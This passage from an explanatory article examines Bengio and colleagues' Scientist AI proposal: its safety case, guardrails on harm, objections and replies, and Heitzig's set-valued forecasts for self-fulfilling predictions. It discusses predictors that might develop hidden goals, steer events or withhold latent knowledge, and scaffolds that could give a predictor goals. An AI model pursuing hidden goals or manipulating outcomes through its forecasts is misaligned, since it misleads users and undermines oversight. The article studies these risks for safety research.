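Under a simpler result that uses neither quantity, the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This assumes that answers acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become a risk of about 2 per cent. The scaffold would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

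### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that sorting data into facts and claims means taking sides on questions such as whether moral statements can be true. They reply that people who disagree about this can still agree that a certain person said torture is wrong, which is all the dataset records. As a result, they can't promise the predictor will find the right answer to a moral question.

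Another worry is that, outside science, the dataset will consist almost entirely of claims, so the predictor might treat "x is true" as meaning "people say x". The proposed answer is that one fact can explain many separate claims more simply than a different cause for each. The proposal presents this as an assumption that developers should test, for example by checking whether the predictor's answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated. Questions that most people get wrong would be a harder test, because the true answer differs from the common one.

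A capable predictor might also learn to make the world easier to predict. Training doesn't reward this, because the dataset is already fixed and nothing the predictor does to the world can lower its current loss. But a network might develop goals that training never rewarded. The argument for safety then depends entirely on dangerous predictors being rare, so it is only as strong as the case for a small R.

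A model may also have knowledge that its answers do not reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. This design requires the Explainer to put its reasons into words and the predictor to judge each one, so a false rationale would tend to conflict with the predictor's other probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concede that this would miss knowledge the model can't express in language. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that users can still trust the system when it expresses high confidence, because it may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

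One objection is that nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The reply is that approximation errors call for wider safety margins but don't create a reward for steering events. Another objection is that useful AI systems must search, experiment and use tools. The reply is that the scaffold can do these things under written rules while the predictor only estimates probabilities.

### What the safety case leaves out

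The paper lists what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and reports no experiments. Its safety argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, people who misuse accurate answers, or an agent built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

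The argument also covers only one predictor at a time. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several of their predictors could interact badly, as two counterfactual oracles can.

The gap around agents may soon matter, because Bengio plans to build an agent. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that an honest predictor could guide one by estimating how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. A company choosing between wind and solar could likewise ask the predictor for the chance of a profit under each and take the better one. An expert in a decision market might gain by disparaging solar, but the predictor would not, because no payment depends on the choice. The company would still never learn whether the forecast for the rejected option was right.

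An older theorem from Bengio's group limits the true probability of harm, assuming that a correct theory of the world is among those the system considers. The post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking this assumption would amount to solving the safety problem the theorem was meant to address. The 2026 bound avoids this difficulty by using the posterior's own estimates of harm. But the difficulty returns in checking whether those estimates capture the real hazards, a question Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle.

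The post also notes that no theorem about training can stop someone from adding a scaffold that gives the predictor goals. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

No working system can test these arguments yet. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview with Wiblin, while a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions.

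### When several answers would come true

A predictor with no stake in events can say what would follow from any announcement, but something still has to decide which forecast to announce. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, which looks for a fixed point:

q = Q(y | x, the system announces q).

If several predictions qualify, the scaffold chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, it would announce a 10 per cent chance of a run in the bank-run example, instead of 90 per cent.

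If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can announce the forecast closest to one. In Hudson's intensive-care unit, that is again 70 per cent, so the patients would not get the extra care and most would die. The guardrail would allow this forecast if the unit also gave no extra care when it received no forecast, because announcing 70 per cent would then be no worse than announcing nothing. The unit could avoid this by asking for a separate forecast for each treatment.

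In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) looks for a way to keep the system from choosing between fixed points. The system reports a set of probabilities instead of just one, and a rule chosen in advance determines the set.

Suppose a town wants to know whether a new ferry service will survive its first year. If residents hear a forecast of 50 per cent or more, enough of them buy season tickets to give the ferry an 80 per cent chance. If they hear a lower forecast, few buy tickets and the chance is 20 per cent. With no forecast, the chance is 40 per cent. A forecast of either 20 or 80 per cent would therefore be accurate if announced. When residents hear several figures, they respond to the midpoint between the lowest and highest.

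| What residents hear | Ferry's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 20% or 40% | 20% |
| 20%, 40% or 80% | 80% |

Heitzig asks for a set of probabilities that includes the resulting probability whichever of its values readers take seriously, even if they take none seriously. Every value in the set must also arise in this way. The system reports the smallest such set. The search for it starts with the probability when residents hear nothing, which is 40 per cent. If they hear 40 per cent, the probability becomes 20 per cent, so the system adds 20 to the set. Hearing 20, or both figures, leads to 20 again, so the search ends with the set of 20 and 40 per cent.

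This set leaves out 80 per cent, although a forecast of 80 per cent would also come true. Heitzig therefore offers a second rule, under which the predictor reports the smallest suitable set that includes every self-confirming forecast and the result of giving no forecast. For the ferry, that set is 20, 40 and 80 per cent.

Both rules leave the system nothing to choose, but the designers have to choose between the rules, and their choice can decide what happens. The ferry has a 20 per cent chance of surviving if residents hear the smaller set and an 80 per cent chance if they hear the larger one. The designers can choose before anyone asks about the ferry, which keeps the system from favouring a particular outcome, but their choice still affects the ferry's chances.

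From the larger set, the town could learn that the ferry's survival depends on whether residents believe it will survive, which a single forecast would not show. The town could then promise to refund season tickets if the service closed, so that residents could buy them without having to trust the forecast. A cautious lender could plan for the lowest figure.

A guardrail could use a set too. Heitzig suggests letting the guardrail release an answer, withhold it or refer it to someone else. If the limit on the risk of harm were 5 per cent, it could release an answer with an estimated risk of 1 to 3 per cent, withhold one with a risk of 7 to 12 per cent, and refer one with a risk of 2 to 9 per cent.

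Sets are less useful when they are wide. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about her startup's chance of success, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be accurate if made. The smallest set runs from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few scattered values up to 40, and leaves out 80 and 90. The larger set runs from 10 to 90 per cent, so she learns little from it except that expectations affect her chance of success.

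The answer can be a simple interval if a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, and people react smoothly and don't overreact to ranges. The interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the wind farm, it would be 57 to 60 per cent.

To work out any of these sets, the system has to know how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig lists how it could know this as an open question, because only the result of the actual announcement can be observed.

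### What refusing feedback costs

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 version of the proposal, argues that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. A correlation can have several causal explanations, and experiments are the usual way to tell them apart. A commenter replied that an AI system could learn a lot about causation by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The dataset can also include past experiments. But unlike the tax advisor trained by Asawa and colleagues, the predictor cannot learn by trial and error from the effects of its own answers.

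Training the predictor this way also gives up one means of correcting errors that appear only in use. Suppose the dataset covers only wind farms on land, and the predictor gives offshore farms a 70 per cent chance of profit when the true figure is 50 per cent. A forecaster that kept learning from its scores would start to correct this after the first few dozen results. The predictor's training does not use those results, but users can include them in their next question, and an honest predictor will then lower its estimate.

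Putting results in the question helps when the predictor lacks information, but it doesn't correct wrong conclusions from information the predictor already has. If the network misjudges how much the offshore results matter, developers can correct it only by adding the results to a new dataset and training again. They must also retrain the guardrail this way if it keeps underestimating some kind of harm, though they can lower its threshold in the meantime. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, can keep learning from the answers nobody reads.

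Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later outcomes to a new dataset as evidence for retraining, but not to choose between predictors based on what happened after people used their answers. Such selection would again favour self-fulfilling forecasts.
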